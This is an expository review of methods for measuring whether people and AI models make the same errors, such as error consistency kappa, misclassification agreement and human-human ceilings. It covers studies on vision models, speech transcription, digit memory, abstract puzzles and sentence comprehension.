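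Misclassification agreement is calculated using only the items that both parties got wrong. The observed agreement is the share of these items on which they gave the same wrong answer. To find the expected agreement, the evaluator takes each label, multiplies the share of these items to which one party gave it by the share to which the other did, and adds up the results for all labels. The formula for kappa then gives the misclassification agreement from the observed and expected agreement.

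Suppose a person and a model both misclassify the same 50 pictures and give the same wrong answer on 30 of them, an observed agreement of 0.6. If both use five labels equally often, the agreement expected by chance is 5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2, and misclassification agreement is (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5. If instead both answer "dog" 70% of the time and use three other labels 10% of the time each, the expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, and misclassification agreement is only 0.17. It is lower because a person and a model that both default to "dog" when unsure will often agree, even if they are responding to different things in the picture.

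Misclassification agreement is unsuitable for questions with few options. If there are only two, parties who are both wrong must have given the same answer, so the measure will normally be 1. With three equally common options, even random guessers would score 0.25 on average, because each has only two wrong answers to choose from. With 16 options, as in many image tests, this effect is negligible.

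It also needs a lot of data. In the invented test of 1,000 items, the parties with unrelated errors had only ten shared errors, too few to show much about which wrong answers they tend to give.

Class-level error divergence, the other measure that Xu and colleagues proposed, does not need shared errors or even the same items. For each correct label, the evaluator works out how each party's wrong answers are distributed. If a person mistakes bears for dogs 80% of the time and for cats 20% of the time, the distribution for bears is (0.8, 0.2). The difference between two distributions P and Q is their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

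JSD = ½ × the sum of P log₂(P/M) + ½ × the sum of Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no label in common. A model that calls 60% of its misread bears dogs and 40% cats has a divergence of about 0.035 from the person. A model that calls them all books has a divergence of 1, even if both models have the same error rate. The evaluator adds up the divergences for all the correct labels, weighting each by the number of errors on that label. Xu and colleagues also add a small constant to every count so that labels with few errors don't produce extreme values.

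The weights in the published formula are counts, so a longer test gives a larger total even if the pattern of errors stays the same. Dividing by the total weight allows tests of different lengths to be compared.

Class-level error divergence can be calculated from a published table of which labels a system confused, without its answers to individual items, so it can include older systems that nobody can run any more. It can also compare errors made on different sets of images, and Xu and colleagues used it in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* to compare people's mistakes under different kinds of visual distortion. However, it ignores which items went wrong. Two parties whose only errors are mistaking some bears for dogs have a divergence of 0, even if they never do so on the same picture.

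### How closely do people agree with each other?

A kappa of 0.4 between a model and a person may be as high as the kappa between two people. The human-human ceiling is the agreement between the errors of different people, and evaluators usually calculate it as the average kappa over all pairs. *More Accurate, Less Human* calculated it for ten people who identified objects from 80 silhouettes. The average over the 45 pairs was 0.49, but individual pairs ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, so a single pair would not have given a reliable estimate of the ceiling.

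The word "ceiling" is misleading, because a model can exceed this average. Suppose three people each make 100 errors in 1,000 items and each pair shares 50. All three fail on 25 of the items, and each pair shares another 25 that the third person gets right. A model that fails wherever at least two of the people fail also makes 100 errors (25 + 3 × 25), and it shares 75 of them with each person. Its kappa with each person is 0.72, while their kappa with each other is 0.44. The model's kappa is higher because it avoids the errors that only one person makes.

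A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, calculated the limit for a widely used image test. The average kappa between people was 0.43, but the set of answers that best matched theirs would have an average kappa of 0.674 with them. They illustrate the idea with one person who is always right, another who is always wrong, and a model that is right half the time. The model agrees with each person half the time, while the two people never agree. The example holds only for raw agreement, since kappa would be 0 for every pair.

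A model can score above the human average and still fall within the range of individual people's scores, so an above-average score does not make it "more human than people". To check, an evaluator can compare each person with the average of all the others and see where the model falls among those scores. In the silhouette test, people's scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.62, with a mean of 0.49. The best models scored 0.54 to 0.59, above the mean but within the human range.

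In their study of distorted images, Xu and colleagues divide a model's score by the human one, which helps compare easy and hard conditions. A model with a kappa of 0.3 where people reach 0.4 gets a ratio of 0.75. But the ratio becomes unstable when people hardly agree with each other, because 0.02 divided by 0.01 would make a model that barely agrees with people look twice as consistent as a person. Xu and colleagues leave out conditions in which people do no better than chance.

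Differences in accuracy can also make a model's errors look less like people's than they are. Klein and colleagues point out that people tend to have similar accuracies, which allows the kappas between them to be higher. If a model is much more or less accurate than people, part of its distance from the ceiling comes from that difference in accuracy rather than from which items it fails on.

The ceiling changes with the test. Wolff and colleagues note that if people have plenty of time and the items are easy, most of their remaining errors may be lapses of attention or slips of the hand. These errors are more or less random, so the agreement between people goes down.

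### Applying the measures to transcripts

An image test has a fixed list of items, but a transcript can contain words that are not in the reference. Each substitution or omission affects a particular reference word, so an evaluator can mark each reference word as right or wrong for both transcribers and calculate kappa. This calculation leaves out insertions because they don't correspond to any reference word.

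A word-level kappa does not count inserted words, because it compares only the words that were spoken. A transcript that differs from the reference only by an added "not" would therefore count as perfect. Suppose a person and a speech recogniser each get 100 of 1,000 spoken words wrong and share 50 of these errors, which gives a kappa of 0.44. If the recogniser also writes 200 invented words during silences, its word error rate rises from 10% to 30%, but kappa stays the same.

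Goldwater, Jurafsky and Manning (2010), in *Which words are hard to recognize?*, dealt with this by sharing the blame. It is impossible to know which neighbouring word caused an insertion, so they assign part of it to the words on both sides. The error score of a reference word is

omission + substitution + a × (number of insertions next to it)

The first two terms are 1 or 0. The researchers chose a so that the average score for the whole test equals the word error rate. The value of a would be exactly 0.5 if every insertion had two neighbours, but an insertion at the start or end of an utterance has only one, so a was 0.584 for one recogniser and 0.672 for the other.

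These scores are not simply right or wrong, so the evaluator has to compare them with a correlation or choose a cut-off before calculating kappa. The method also fails when a recogniser inserts words where nobody spoke, because there are no neighbouring words to assign the errors to. Goldwater and colleagues removed more than 200 such insertions from one recogniser's output before their analysis. These came from a call in which the other speaker was faintly audible on the line, but a hallucination during silence would pose the same problem.

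The evaluator can also treat the gaps between words as items. A reference of N words has N + 1 gaps, including those before the first word and after the last, and each gap is wrong if the transcript has extra words there. A silent clip has no words but still has one gap, so this method can include hallucinations. The evaluator can then calculate one kappa for the words and another for the gaps.

Insertions are usually rare, so the second kappa needs a very long transcript. Suppose that in 1,000 words a person inserts something in 7 gaps and a recogniser in 14, similar to the rates on CallHome, and that 3 of these gaps are the same. Kappa is then 0.28, but it would be 0.18 with 2 shared gaps and 0.38 with 4. The method also counts an extra "a" and an invented sentence as one error each, so the evaluator should report insertion lengths separately.

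The third option is to score whole utterances, counting each one as right only if it has no errors. This includes insertions and avoids arguments about where they belong, but differences in utterance length can make the two sets of errors look more similar than they are. If half the utterances have 2 words and half have 30, and a person and a machine each get 6% of words wrong at random, each will transcribe about 88% of the short utterances perfectly but only 16% of the long ones. Both therefore fail mostly on long utterances, which gives a kappa of about 0.53 even though their errors on individual words are unrelated. Comparing only utterances of similar length, or cutting the recording into pieces with equal numbers of words, removes most of this effect.

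With all these methods, confidence intervals should account for any dependence between errors. One unclear phrase can cause several errors in a row, so 1,000 words contain less independent evidence than 1,000 separate images. An evaluator should bootstrap by resampling whole utterances, or whole conversations if there are enough of them, because resampling single words would make the interval too narrow.

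Misclassification agreement works for words that both parties got wrong, counting an omission as one of the possible answers. The correction for chance is especially important here. On CallHome, omissions made up 61% of the reference words that people got wrong and 34% of those the recogniser got wrong. If the same shares held for the words that both got wrong, the two would omit the same word about 21% of the time by chance. To find out whether they misheard words in the same way, an evaluator should also calculate the measure for shared substitutions alone.

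## Do people and vision models fail on the same images?

When Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency in 2020, people and image classifiers mostly failed on different images. By 2026, a few commercial models made errors that matched people's about as closely as one person's errors match another's, but only on one small test. On a much broader set of altered images, the errors of the models tested so far still match people's less closely than that.

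### The 2020 comparison

The ten people in the main experiments saw three kinds of altered picture: 1,280 that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another (say, a cat with the skin of an elephant), 160 line drawings and 160 silhouettes. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the person chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. The 16 classifiers were convolutional networks, which build up their analysis of a picture from small patches. They had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

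The average kappa between two people was 0.331 on the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a widely used network. AlexNet, which dates from 2012, had a slightly higher kappa with people, at 0.080. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain's visual system, had a kappa of 0.066 with people but 0.711 with ResNet-50. Agreement between people and networks was also close to chance on line drawings.

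The networks agreed with each other more than people agreed with each other on all three kinds of picture. The highest kappa, 0.793, was between an 18-layer network and a 121-layer network of a different design. A second network of this kind would be a poor check on the first, because it would usually fail on the same pictures.

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks very probably use different strategies. The low kappas are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because people were far more accurate than the networks, and unequal accuracy lowers the highest kappa possible. The last column of the table below gives that maximum at the average accuracies.

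| | People's accuracy (%) | Networks' accuracy (%) | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting shape and texture | 62–86, average 78 | 12–27, average 18 | 0.12 |
| Line drawings | 61–96, average 87 | 14–38, average 23 | 0.08 |
| Silhouettes | 64–85, average 75 | 24–56, average 45 | 0.43 |

A kappa near zero was almost unavoidable on the first two kinds of picture, and ResNet-50's 0.068 was more than half of the maximum possible. Agreement with people was higher on silhouettes, where the maximum was also higher. The networks had similar accuracies, so this problem does not affect the finding that they agree closely with each other.

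On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, however, the accuracy gap reflects a different kind of error. Only answers that named the shape counted as correct, and these networks mostly went by texture. A network that answers "elephant" for a cat with elephant skin is marked wrong, even though it has recognised a texture that is in the picture. Training on pictures with altered textures made networks rely more on shape, and their errors became more like people's. Kappa was about 0.07 for networks that followed the shape 21% of the time and 0.195 for one that followed it 81% of the time.

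### Which differences between models are reliable?

Many later studies use model-vs-human, a 2021 benchmark that applies the same method to 17 kinds of altered picture, typically with four to six people for each. Klein and colleagues could not clearly separate any model from its neighbours in the benchmark's ranking of 52 models, but they confirmed that people are more consistent with each other than the models are with people.

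The ranking as a whole was also fairly stable. When Klein and colleagues resampled the answers, the new rankings had an average correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.88 with the original, which means that about 94% of model pairs kept their order.

Klein and colleagues found more uncertainty in Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models by how closely they resemble the brain and uses some of the same human answers. Among its 30 most human-consistent models, one clearly ranked first, but any of the others in the top ten could have been second. Klein and colleagues estimated this uncertainty from simulated answers because Brain-Score does not store the models' answers to individual pictures.

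The measured gap between people and models is well established, but its cause is less clear. In many of the comparisons Klein and colleagues examined, the model and the person differed greatly in accuracy, so some of the gap would exist even if the same pictures were hard for both.

### How difficulty changes the ranking

A benchmark average also mixes easy pictures with ones that nobody can recognise. Xu and colleagues sorted the distorted pictures in model-vs-human by how hard people found them. They converted each accuracy a to a logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values close to 100%, and calculated

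difficulty score = (average logit for the distorted pictures − average logit for undistorted ones) / standard deviation for undistorted ones

The average logit for undistorted pictures was 2.14, an accuracy of about 89%, and the standard deviation was 0.28. If people get 70% of some blurred pictures right, the logit is 0.85, which is 4.6 standard deviations below the average, so the score is −4.6. The score puts different distortions on one scale, so it can show that blur and a filter that keeps only fine detail are equally hard for people, even though they look nothing alike.

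The scores fell into four groups. Xu and colleagues left out the hardest group and ranked 31 models on moderately and severely distorted pictures. They ranked the models by the average of error consistency and misclassification agreement relative to the human figure.

- **On moderately distorted pictures**, convolutional networks and vision-language models (which learn to match pictures with text) failed more like people than vision transformers did. Vision transformers divide a picture into patches and relate every patch to every other.
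- **On severely distorted pictures**, vision transformers and vision-language models were about equally close to people, and convolutional networks were well behind. With heavy blur or noise, the convolutional networks' kappa with people was almost zero.

Testing at only one level of distortion could therefore have made either convolutional networks or vision transformers look more human-like, depending on the level. The families also differ in training data, so their design may not explain these results.

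Overall, no model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. But several models, when misreading the same moderately distorted picture as a person, chose the same wrong label nearly as often as two people did. Xu and colleagues suggest that mild distortion can create a "false lead", a resemblance to some other object that misleads both people and models. These false leads become rarer as distortion increases. When contrast was very low, people still agreed closely on which pictures they could not recognise, but hardly at all on what to call them.

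The distortions in older benchmarks are also no longer new to many models, because blurred and noisy pictures are common on the web. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced six artificial distortions that models were unlikely to have met in training. The study tested 58 models and 19 people, who looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds. The best model was right 67.5% of the time and the average person 47.0%. Two vision transformers, BEiT v2 and ViT-B, had almost the same overall accuracy as the average person but had different strengths.

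| Accuracy (%) | Average person | BEiT v2 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six distortions | 47.0 | 47.7 | 47.1 |
| Mosaic of other pictures | 50.8 | 52.4 | 46.4 |
| Redrawn in vertical lines | 43.6 | 44.8 | 42.8 |
| Shifted strips and colours | 71.0 | 63.2 | 62.0 |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 53.1 | 70.2 | 71.4 |
| Covered with geometric shapes | 34.3 | 11.8 | 42.4 |
| Covered with small photo patches | 29.1 | 43.8 | 17.6 |

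Both models are at human level overall, but BEiT v2 was only a third as accurate as people when shapes covered the object, and ViT-B was much less accurate than people when photo patches covered it. At the highest intensity, the patches covered about 92% of the object, so Li and colleagues suspect that models that still answered correctly were using the visible background.

Kappa between these models and people was at most about 0.4, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that models use different strategies from people. However, only one person saw each picture, so the data don't show whether 0.4 is far below the agreement between two people or close to it.

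### Silhouettes and the models of 2026

Models first reached the ceiling in *More Accurate, Less Human*, which compared 45 models, from ResNet-50 to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with the ten people from the 2020 silhouette experiment. The test used only half of the original silhouettes, 80 pictures with five in each of the 16 categories, because the researchers needed the other half to teach the 15 models that do not produce text how to sort silhouettes into those categories. The other 30 models received each silhouette with a list of the categories and chose one.

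Thirty-four models were more accurate than the average person, but only four of them reached the human-human ceiling. The table shows these four and some of the others.

| | Accuracy (%) | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9 | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5 | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2 | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 85.1 | 0.493 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1 | 0.478 |
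| CLIP | 75.0 | 0.453 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7 | 0.389 |
| SigLIP | 83.8 | 0.365 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2 | 0.329 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.8 | 0.315 |

Unequal accuracy could explain the low kappa values in 2020, but not those here. A model as accurate as SigLIP could have a kappa of up to about 0.66 with a typical person. SigLIP's was 0.365, so it often failed on different silhouettes from people. Newer models' errors were not reliably more like people's. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were both more accurate than Opus 4.6, but their errors were much less like people's.

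With only 80 pictures, however, the kappa values are very uncertain. If two people each get a quarter of the 80 pictures wrong and have a kappa of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.72. Comparing a model with the average of ten people removes some of this noise, but not the part that comes from the choice of pictures. GPT-5.4-Pro gave no usable answer for six silhouettes, so its result is based on only 74.

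Small changes in the ceiling would also change how many models reach it. Four do now, but eight would if it were 0.02 lower, and only three would if it were 0.01 higher. Among 45 models, a few whose true agreement is slightly below the ceiling will probably score above it by chance. The result is good evidence that the best models are now in the human range on silhouettes, but weak evidence about which models those are.

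### What the models see

The remaining differences may arise partly because people and models receive different information. In model-vs-human, people see each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise that interrupts visual processing. Human vision is relatively insensitive to fine detail at such short exposures, while a model receives every pixel.

In February 2026, Wolff and colleagues reported that blurring pictures made models' errors more like people's. Imagen, an image generator, had the highest published kappa on the benchmark (0.31) when used as a classifier. Other researchers had suggested that its errors were human-like because it had learned to generate pictures. But Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. Wolff and colleagues did the same to the input of OpenCLIP, a vision-language model that does not generate pictures, and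 also tried blurring it, without retraining the model.

| Input to OpenCLIP | Kappa with people | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 0.28 | 78 |
| Shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged again | 0.35 | 75 |
| Blurred | 0.37 | 72 |
| People, for comparison | 0.43 | 72 |

Blurring closed more than half of the gap between OpenCLIP and people, and it helped almost every other model the researchers tried. They had chosen the amount of blur that worked best on these pictures, which could make the benefit look larger than it is. But they also tried a filter based on published measurements of human sensitivity to detail at 200 milliseconds, and kappa rose to 0.365. This is stronger evidence, because those measurements were independent of the errors on this test.

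Blurring also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to the human level, and equal accuracies allow a higher kappa, but this probably isn't the main reason kappa rose. Before blurring, when the accuracies were 78% and 72%, kappa could have been as high as 0.84 but was only 0.28. These figures are averages over many kinds of picture, though, and the maximum may have been lower for some of them.

Part of the difference between people and models in earlier studies may therefore come from the visual information each receives rather than from how they decide. A person who glances at a picture and a model that analyses the full file are doing somewhat different tasks. Wolff and colleagues did not test longer viewing times, and the same blur might not help when people can see more detail and move their eyes.

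Differences in input cannot fully explain the variation in kappa. Silhouettes have no texture or internal detail to lose, but kappa still ranged from 0.17 to 0.59 in the 2026 silhouette test. Training also matters. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained 11 networks with the same design and data, varying only the balance between learning to label pictures and learning what pictures usually look like. Networks that learned a mixture of the two made more human-like errors than those that learned only one, but their errors were still less human-like than Imagen's.

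A model's score can also depend on how researchers obtain its answers. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues converted ResNet-50's 1,000 ImageNet categories into the 16 on the test, and the model recognised 54% of the silhouettes. In the 2026 study, researchers instead compared each silhouette with examples from the other half of the set, and the model recognised 74%. The two sets of pictures differed slightly, but such a large change suggests that the network had learned more about the shapes than its original answers showed.

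### When reports disagree about the ceiling

Xu and colleagues found no model near the human-human ceiling, while *More Accurate, Less Human* found four that reached it. These results are compatible because the two studies tested different models on different pictures. Xu and colleagues tested model designs from about 2014 to 2022 on distorted photographs, with four people for each distortion. They also checked whether models gave the same wrong answers as people, which is a stricter test than whether they failed on the same pictures. None of the models included in both studies, such as ResNet-50 and versions of CLIP, reached the ceiling in either one.

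The ceiling also varies. The average kappa between two people was 0.33 on pictures with conflicting shape and texture and 0.49 on the 80 silhouettes. Even for closely related sets of pictures, Wolff and colleagues use a ceiling of 0.43 and Chang Ortega and colleagues use 0.39, so a model with a kappa of 0.41 would exceed the second ceiling but not the first.

Anyone who says a model "reaches the human ceiling" therefore needs to name the model, the pictures and the viewing time. Running the four successful models on the distorted photographs would directly test whether the silhouette result holds more widely.

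A model that makes human-like errors on one task may not respond like people on another. *More Accurate, Less Human* also tested models on choosing which of three objects was least like the other two. Claude Opus 4.6, which had made the most human-like errors on silhouettes, gave the most common human answer only 40% of the time, compared with 39% for a model that always chose the object in the same position.

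## Do language models make human mistakes in memory, language and reasoning?

Recalling a list of digits is like transcribing speech in that the correct answer is a known sequence and errors can be wrong, missing or extra items. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave this test and nine other memory tasks to 50 people and nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. People saw the digits one at a time and then typed them in order. Each length had two sequences, and the test ended when a participant got both wrong. The score was the longest length at which both were right. People averaged 6.88 digits, while every model recalled sequences of up to 20 digits perfectly.

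Wang and colleagues tried to make the models forget, because a model that makes no errors can't be compared with people by the kinds of error it makes. Telling the models to act as human participants had no effect on this test. Adding a reminder that people have limited memory made a few of them noticeably more human-like. Another method, Compactor, gave the model four slots for notes because people can hold about four chunks of information in mind at once. The model read the digits, filled the slots and then had to answer from its notes alone.

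The researchers judged the result by comparing the distributions of scores:

human-likeness = 1 − the area between the two cumulative score curves

A cumulative curve shows what share of participants scored at or below each level, and the area between the human and model curves is expressed as a fraction of the whole scale. If the scale runs from 0 to 20, models that always score 20 are 13.12 points above the human average of 6.88. That gap is 0.66 of the scale, and subtracting it from 1 gives a human-likeness of 0.34. The note slots raised one small model's human-likeness by 0.61, which would put it at about 0.95.

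The models' wrong answers still differed from people's. Among models with the memory reminder, 87% of wrong sequences had the right length, compared with 55% for people. These models often repeated the whole sequence with one or two wrong digits in the middle, such as 6 7 2 6 8 8 2 7 4 9 9 for 6 7 2 6 0 8 2 7 4 9 9, which would be a substitution in a transcript. Compactor often cut the sequence short, giving 3 1 0 3 4 for 3 1 0 3 4 1 3 1, with three omissions at the end. Wang and colleagues found that both patterns were unusual in people.

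How often one error followed another also differed. After a wrong digit, the next digit was wrong 71.2% of the time for people, 56.1% for models with the reminder and 94.1% for Compactor. When a sequence stops early, every remaining digit is missing, so errors nearly always follow errors. A single changed digit is usually followed by a correct one. People were in between, perhaps because they sometimes lose a digit and carry on. If someone leaves the 0 out of the eleven-digit sequence above, every later digit moves forward one place. Comparing the sequences position by position then gives six errors, whereas the alignment used for word error rate gives one omission.

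These percentages average over models, and the reminder had much effect on only a few of them, so the 87% may mostly reflect the behavior of those few. Examples of human answers helped more. When Wang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the complete digit-test results of five participants, its scores became more human-like, but results from a word-recognition test made little difference. The model could apparently copy the errors it was shown in one task but not use them to predict how people would forget in another.

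### Slips of the hand

Models can also reach accuracy similar to people's without being told to imitate them. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people and six models for the plurals of invented words in Catalan, English, Greek or Spanish. The researchers made 30 words in each language by changing the first consonant of real words, as in "fomputer" and "sungus". One older model, BERT, got almost nothing right. The other five did not differ significantly from people in overall accuracy.

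The order of difficulty of the languages differed between people and the five models. Both did best in Spanish, where people were 95.7% accurate. People did worst in English (84.8%), where the models were significantly better than them, and the models did worst in Catalan.

People and models made some of the same errors, which came from applying a plausible rule to the wrong word. Both wrote "sungi", by analogy with "fungi", where the scoring required "sunguses". A more lenient marker might have accepted their answer. Only people made typing errors, changed "fomputer" back into "computer", or added stray words such as "yes" and "more". The models' answers also included unrelated words such as "tree" and "child", but these presumably came from BERT. Many of the errors that only people made look like lapses of attention or slips at the keyboard.

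### Wrong rules in abstract puzzles

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, set such slips aside and looked only for wrong rules. They used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), each of which shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The human answers came from an existing collection with more than 1,700 participants. The machine answers came from Qwen3.5-27B and from GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of reasoning effort. Each model answered 400 puzzles ten times at each setting.

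To explain a wrong answer, the researchers looked for a rule that would produce it:

1. They started with a short program that carries out the correct rule.
2. They gave a language model this program and the wrong answer, and asked it to change a few lines so that the program would produce that answer.
3. They ran the changed program and kept it only if its output matched the wrong answer, with a tolerance of two cells on larger grids.
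4. They had a language model assign the change to one of seven categories or mark it as unclassifiable.

In one puzzle, the solver should colour the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red. That rule works for the first two examples but not the third.

The method found programs for 49% of the human errors and for 52% to 63% of the model errors, depending on the setting. The most common category for both people and models was using the wrong feature, as in the example with the rightmost shape. Their wrong rules also tended to be simpler than the correct ones, based on a comparison of the programs that the same procedure produced for wrong and correct answers.

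| | Accuracy (%) | Wrong feature (% of explained errors) | How much shorter the program was (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6 | 63.7 | 11.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3 | 61.6 | 18.6 |
| People | 59.9 | 45.2 | 13.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0 | 49.1 | 23.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0 | 42.6 | 29.3 |

The human error figures seem to cover a wider set of puzzles than the model figures, so small differences between them mean little. Among the rest of the human errors, 12% of the rules left out a step, 11% used the wrong kind of transformation and 22% could not be classified. The weaker model settings also produced more errors that could not be classified.

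LeGris and colleagues then tested whether a classifier could tell human errors from machine errors based only on which operations the changed program had gained or lost. They measured its success by the area under the curve, or AUC. Given one human and one machine error on the same puzzle, the AUC is the probability that the classifier rates the machine's error as more machine-like. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

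For all model settings together, the AUC was 0.65 to 0.69, depending on the type of classifier. It was 0.68 to 0.77 for the two settings less accurate than people, but only 0.57 to 0.63 for the two more accurate ones, which is not reliably above chance. Two clues were that people more often skipped a single drawing or colouring step (about 12% of their errors, against 2% to 9% for the models) and that the models more often added arithmetic (10% to 16%, against 5%).

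The stronger models' errors are therefore hard to distinguish from people's by this method, but that is weak evidence that they are the same. The test used only 56 puzzles, and the classifier counts operations without taking into account how they fit together. People and models also tended to fail on different puzzles. The rank correlation between people's and models' success rates on individual puzzles was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between the model settings.

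The comparison also leaves out many failures. The researchers removed about 16% of the distinct wrong human grids because they were blank, copied or within two cells of correct, and they filtered the models' answers in the same way. For GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, 411 of 1,153 failures (36%) contained no valid grid to analyse. The procedure also replaced lines without adding any, so it probably missed rules more complicated than the correct one. When tested on 148 artificial errors whose category the researchers knew, the whole procedure labelled at most 76% correctly.

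### Errors that people and models share

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) found much closer agreement between people and models about which questions are hard. They gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenes with two possible completions. In one, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The expected answer is "colder", because the soup is not on the stove, but people and models often chose "warmer". Another scene described someone south of a landmark turning around, which doesn't change their position, and both people and models did worse when the landmark was a painting than when it was Chicago.

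People were right 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The scenes fell into 11 categories, each with some questions about outcomes and others about causes. Across these 22 groups, people's accuracy correlated at 0.89 with how strongly the model gemma-4-12b favoured the correct completion. This was the highest correlation among the 46 models.

The human errors were not just careless guesses, since accuracy correlated at 0.60 across the two occasions when a second group of participants answered questions twice. But each question had only two options, so any two wrong answers to it necessarily match. The study can therefore show only that people and models find the same questions hard.

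To find out why the model made these errors, Studdiford and Lupyan also switched off some of its attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between words. Switching off heads that responded to particular objects, such as the painting, reduced the match with people far more than switching off heads that responded to relations such as "north of". The model's human-like errors therefore depend on the objects in the scene. The researchers think people reason in a similar way, but could not run the same test on them.

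People and language models also share some difficulties in understanding sentences. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) tested seven types of difficult sentence on people and 31 models. Four were garden-path sentences, whose opening suggests the wrong reading, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". People saw each sentence one word at a time, at two words per second, and had five seconds to answer a question such as "Did the man hunt the deer?" Each person answered only one test question, and the researchers collected 5,380 responses.

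People were right on only 28.3% of the difficult sentences. Most questions had two answers, so people were mostly choosing the same wrong one, although running out of time also counted as an error. Misreading the grammar does not fully explain this, because accuracy on this type of sentence rose only from 13% to 19% with the clearer version, "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted". Most people apparently inferred that the man was hunting the deer, which is plausible even though the sentence doesn't say so.

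Amouyal and colleagues tested whether models, like people, did better on the clearer version of each sentence. Models of medium strength generally did. Weak models did badly on both versions and the strongest did well on both, so neither showed the human pattern. For example, in sentences with two easily confused nouns, Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters did better on the clearer version, but smaller and larger ones did not. These results are for the models without extended reasoning. The strength at which models showed the human pattern varied with the type of sentence, and results for one type of garden-path sentence often did not fit this overall trend.

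The seven sentence types also had much the same order of difficulty for some models as for people. The closest match was OpenAI's o4-mini, with a rank correlation of 0.93. A random order of seven items would match that well only about 0.3% of the time, but there would be about a 10% chance of at least one matching that well among 31 random orders. Better evidence is the broader trend for larger models to come closer to the human order, which held in most of the model families whose sizes are public.

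### Questions that are hard for only one side

Results were more mixed for quiz questions. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) compared three models with players of a Japanese quiz app on 3,968 questions. The best model, GPT-4o, was far more accurate than the players, so the researchers also tested it on only the first part of each question. When it saw just the first quarter, its accuracy was close to the human level.

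| Correct answers (%) | All questions | Answer has a Wikipedia article | Answer has no Wikipedia entry | Answer is a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.6 | 41.9 | 40.5 | 39.7 |
| GPT-4o, whole question | 95.0 | 96.6 | 87.3 | 92.2 |
| GPT-4o, first quarter | 44.2 | 47.0 | 26.3 | 18.4 |

Given the whole question, GPT-4o got 12.7% wrong when the answer had no Wikipedia article and 3.4% wrong when it had one. People's error rate hardly changed. The effect of numerical answers is less certain for GPT-4o, because there were only 141 such questions and it got about 11 wrong, compared with the 7 expected from its overall error rate. The effect is clearer for Sarashina2, a model trained mainly on Japanese, which got 16% of these questions wrong, compared with 8% overall.

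In the bottom row, the players and the model have nearly equal accuracy but very different strengths. The conditions also differed. Players could hear more of a question before pressing the buzzer, but the model always had to answer after a quarter of the text, which may not have revealed that the answer was a number. The players' skill is also unknown. Still, questions that people got wrong more often tended to be harder for the models too.

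In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found the opposite relationship. They wrote questions that should be easy for people, covering skills such as counting objects in a picture, following instructions and simple logic. Four people answered each of the 315 candidate questions without a calculator or other digital help, and were right 80.3% of the time. The researchers compared these results with the accuracy of 18 models on the 136 questions they kept for the final test.

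Human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64 across 19 types of question. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the hardest types for the models and among the easiest for people. Of the broader categories, the models were most accurate on mathematical and rule-following questions (98%, compared with 76% for people) and least accurate on vision (83%, compared with 84%).

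Part of this result could come from how the researchers chose the questions. They considered a question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. Where models almost never fail, as in logical deduction, the researchers may have had to write more intricate questions, which people would also find hard. In counting, a simple picture of overlapping objects might have been enough to make a model fail. The difficulties of people and models could therefore overlap more in ordinary use than this test suggests. Kelly and colleagues note that their questions are not a representative sample of everyday ones.

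### Why do the results disagree?

Studies disagree partly because they compare errors at different levels. On the abstract puzzles, people and models made similar kinds of errors but often on different puzzles, so comparing only the kinds of errors or only the puzzles missed would have given a one-sided answer. People and models can also look more alike in broad averages than on individual questions. In the everyday scenes, their results had a correlation of 0.89 across groups of questions, but only 0.40 across a further set of scenes that differed only in details such as the object named.

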